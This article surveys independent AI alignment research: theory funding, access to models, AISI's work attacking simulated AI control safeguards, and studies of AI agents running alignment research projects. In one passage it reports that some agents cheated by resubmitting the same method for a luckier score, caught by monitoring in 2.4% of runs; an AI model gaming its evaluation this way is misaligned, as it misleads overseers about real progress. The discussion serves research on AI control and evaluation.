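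Kidd expects most new agendas to come from people who already know another field well, or who have spent years among alignment researchers. Evan Hubinger, for example, had no doctorate but had spent years at MIRI. In 2021, Wentworth had also hoped to attract outsiders, but Kidd's view is less encouraging for a young newcomer who has only a new theory.

Theory still has some support. Kidd credits Coefficient Giving with backing a range of new research bets, including Principles of Intelligence, a programme for speculative work on interpretability and what agents are. MATS has a theory track, and TAIF accepts individuals with new projects. According to 80,000 Hours, most junior theory jobs are probably at universities, for instance as a doctoral student in a suitable group. The Alignment Research Center said in 2023 that it was open to people with no research background and that it looked for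 signs of creativity, such as ideas for solving open problems like eliciting latent knowledge. A solo attempt at such a problem can therefore help someone get a job, much as a small interpretability project can.

Byrnes and Wentworth, both well-known theorists, built their reputations when the field was much smaller. A newcomer with equally good ideas would have to compete for attention with far more people.

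Experiments have attracted most of the field's money and people, but they haven't necessarily answered the theorists' questions. Kidd says that, judging by resources, the field's main strategy is to build AI that can speed up alignment research. One camp thinks this will never work, because any system strong enough to be useful would already be dangerous. Kidd thinks coding agents have shown otherwise for software engineering, but he accepts that this may not convince people who believe alignment takes serious research judgement.

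Kidd also thinks this strategy gives people a reason to continue with slow theoretical work. A research plan that would take humans decades might take AI systems much less time, so it would help to have already worked out what to ask them to do. If he is right, theorists' work could be useful even if they have no hope of finishing it themselves. This depends on whether the AI systems are trustworthy enough to do the rest, which is one of the theorists' concerns.

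### Access to the newest models

Krueger told Transformer that some researchers feel their work is "less relevant if you don't have model access". Geoffrey Irving once held a similar view. When he left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2023, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. Most of the research he wanted to do seemed to fit better inside an AI company, which had the best models and could work at a larger scale.

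Irving calls this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave the institute. He still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But he thinks people at the companies easily come to see this research as the most important. In his view, that belief, a shared culture and some groupthink lead them to try a fairly narrow range of strategies, which may not be enough.

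AISI's research on AI control is a good example of what outsiders can do. When it began, no company had deployed control safeguards, so even insiders had no real ones to test. Researchers simulated the safeguards and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that check what their AI systems have done.

Irving uses "independent research" to mean research outside the AI companies. He wants more outside organisations and was about to start one himself, but he doesn't discuss people who work alone. His argument about narrow strategies applies to them too, since they can choose a topic that no company would. His experience of AISI is less relevant to them, because AISI has a large staff and government backing.

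Anyone can pay to use most commercial models, which is enough for many tests of behaviour. To look inside a model, a researcher needs one whose parameters are public, but it no longer has to be small enough to run at home. Nanda recommends nnsight, an interpretability tool whose makers host some large models for researchers, including a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. That is nearly six times the size of Chinchilla, which he could examine only because he worked at DeepMind. Outsiders still can't train the newest commercial models or inspect their internals.

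### What AI agents can do for one researcher

In September 2025, Nanda thought language models often beat novices but struggled to beat experts. Less than a year later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a whole research project to run, which they described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

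Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, choose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could build on it.

Each problem had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

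$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

If a model went from 0.4 to 0.7, for instance, *c* was 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results. With three benchmarks, this is:

$$\text{overall score} = \sqrt[3]{c_1 \times c_2 \times c_3}$$

A method that did very well on two benchmarks but achieved nothing on the third scored zero overall, which made it hard to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

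The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each researcher received $150 an hour, so the costs were roughly:

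| Task | Who did it | Hours each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose one method | 1 researcher | up to 8 | up to $1,200 |
| Beat the best human idea | 5 agents | 6.4 on average | about $130 |
| Complete a full search | 5 agents | up to 48 | up to $960 |
| Work on a much larger model for a week | 12 agents | 168 | about $8,100 |

The last row assumes the same hourly price. None of the figures includes the cost of processors, and a full search took about 75 hours of training on an expensive one.

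The comparison put the humans at a disadvantage. They had one attempt each and couldn't see how it did, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150, some of which would have been lucky. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. It mostly shows that many attempts can beat an expert's first guess. The agents also didn't seem to need the experts' ideas. They did no better in 30 further runs that started from a human proposal than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

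### A team for one person, or a bigger bill

Agents arguably give a person working alone the engineering capacity of a team. In 2022 Nanda needed co-authors to repeat his analysis on other networks, and agents could now do much of this checking. Someone with about $1,000 for agents and some more for processors could try over a hundred training methods in two days. Kidd expects coding agents to reduce the technical skill people need to contribute. One person has already had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020, which would otherwise have taken several people.

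Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship, though, and Kirchner works at the company, so they were not running these agents as independent researchers. They also used agents to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which no outsider could do. With only about 2,400 examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems.

Another conclusion is that good judgement and money for computing will now limit what people can do. If everyone has agents, someone who can afford 100 of them has an advantage over someone who can afford five. In January 2026, though, Kidd said that hardly any MATS fellows ran short of computing and that most spent far less than their $12,000 budgets. MATS has since offered much larger budgets, perhaps because agents allowed fellows to make good use of more computing, though it may have had other reasons.

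Human judgement mattered even in a study where the agents did most of the work. People chose the ten problems and how to measure them. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Some agents also cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. A person working alone would need similar safeguards, and would have no colleague to notice if they were missing.

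The study also avoided problems where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right, and gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example. So it is poor evidence about how much agents can help with the questions people worked on alone around 2019.

Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested whether the agents could also supply the judgement. Their paper, *TASTE* (August 2026), asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about once in 26 tries, so the model may have had little or no skill. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

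*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) points out that expert opinion is an imperfect standard, because people often change their minds about which idea is better once someone has tried them. But models also do badly when judged against what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar topics and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the models' proposals as less likely to succeed than the real papers. They gave the worst ratings to ideas that appeared in no human paper, so the models don't seem to have found good directions that people had missed.

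But models can learn a narrower kind of judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* tested whether models could choose the better direction partway through a long task. Advice from a model trained to make these choices raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%.

A person working alone may soon need less help choosing the next step in a project, but they still have to decide which problem is worth months of work, and a mentor helps most with that decision. A useful experiment would give independent researchers and fellows with mentors the same agents and budget, then compare their research after six months.
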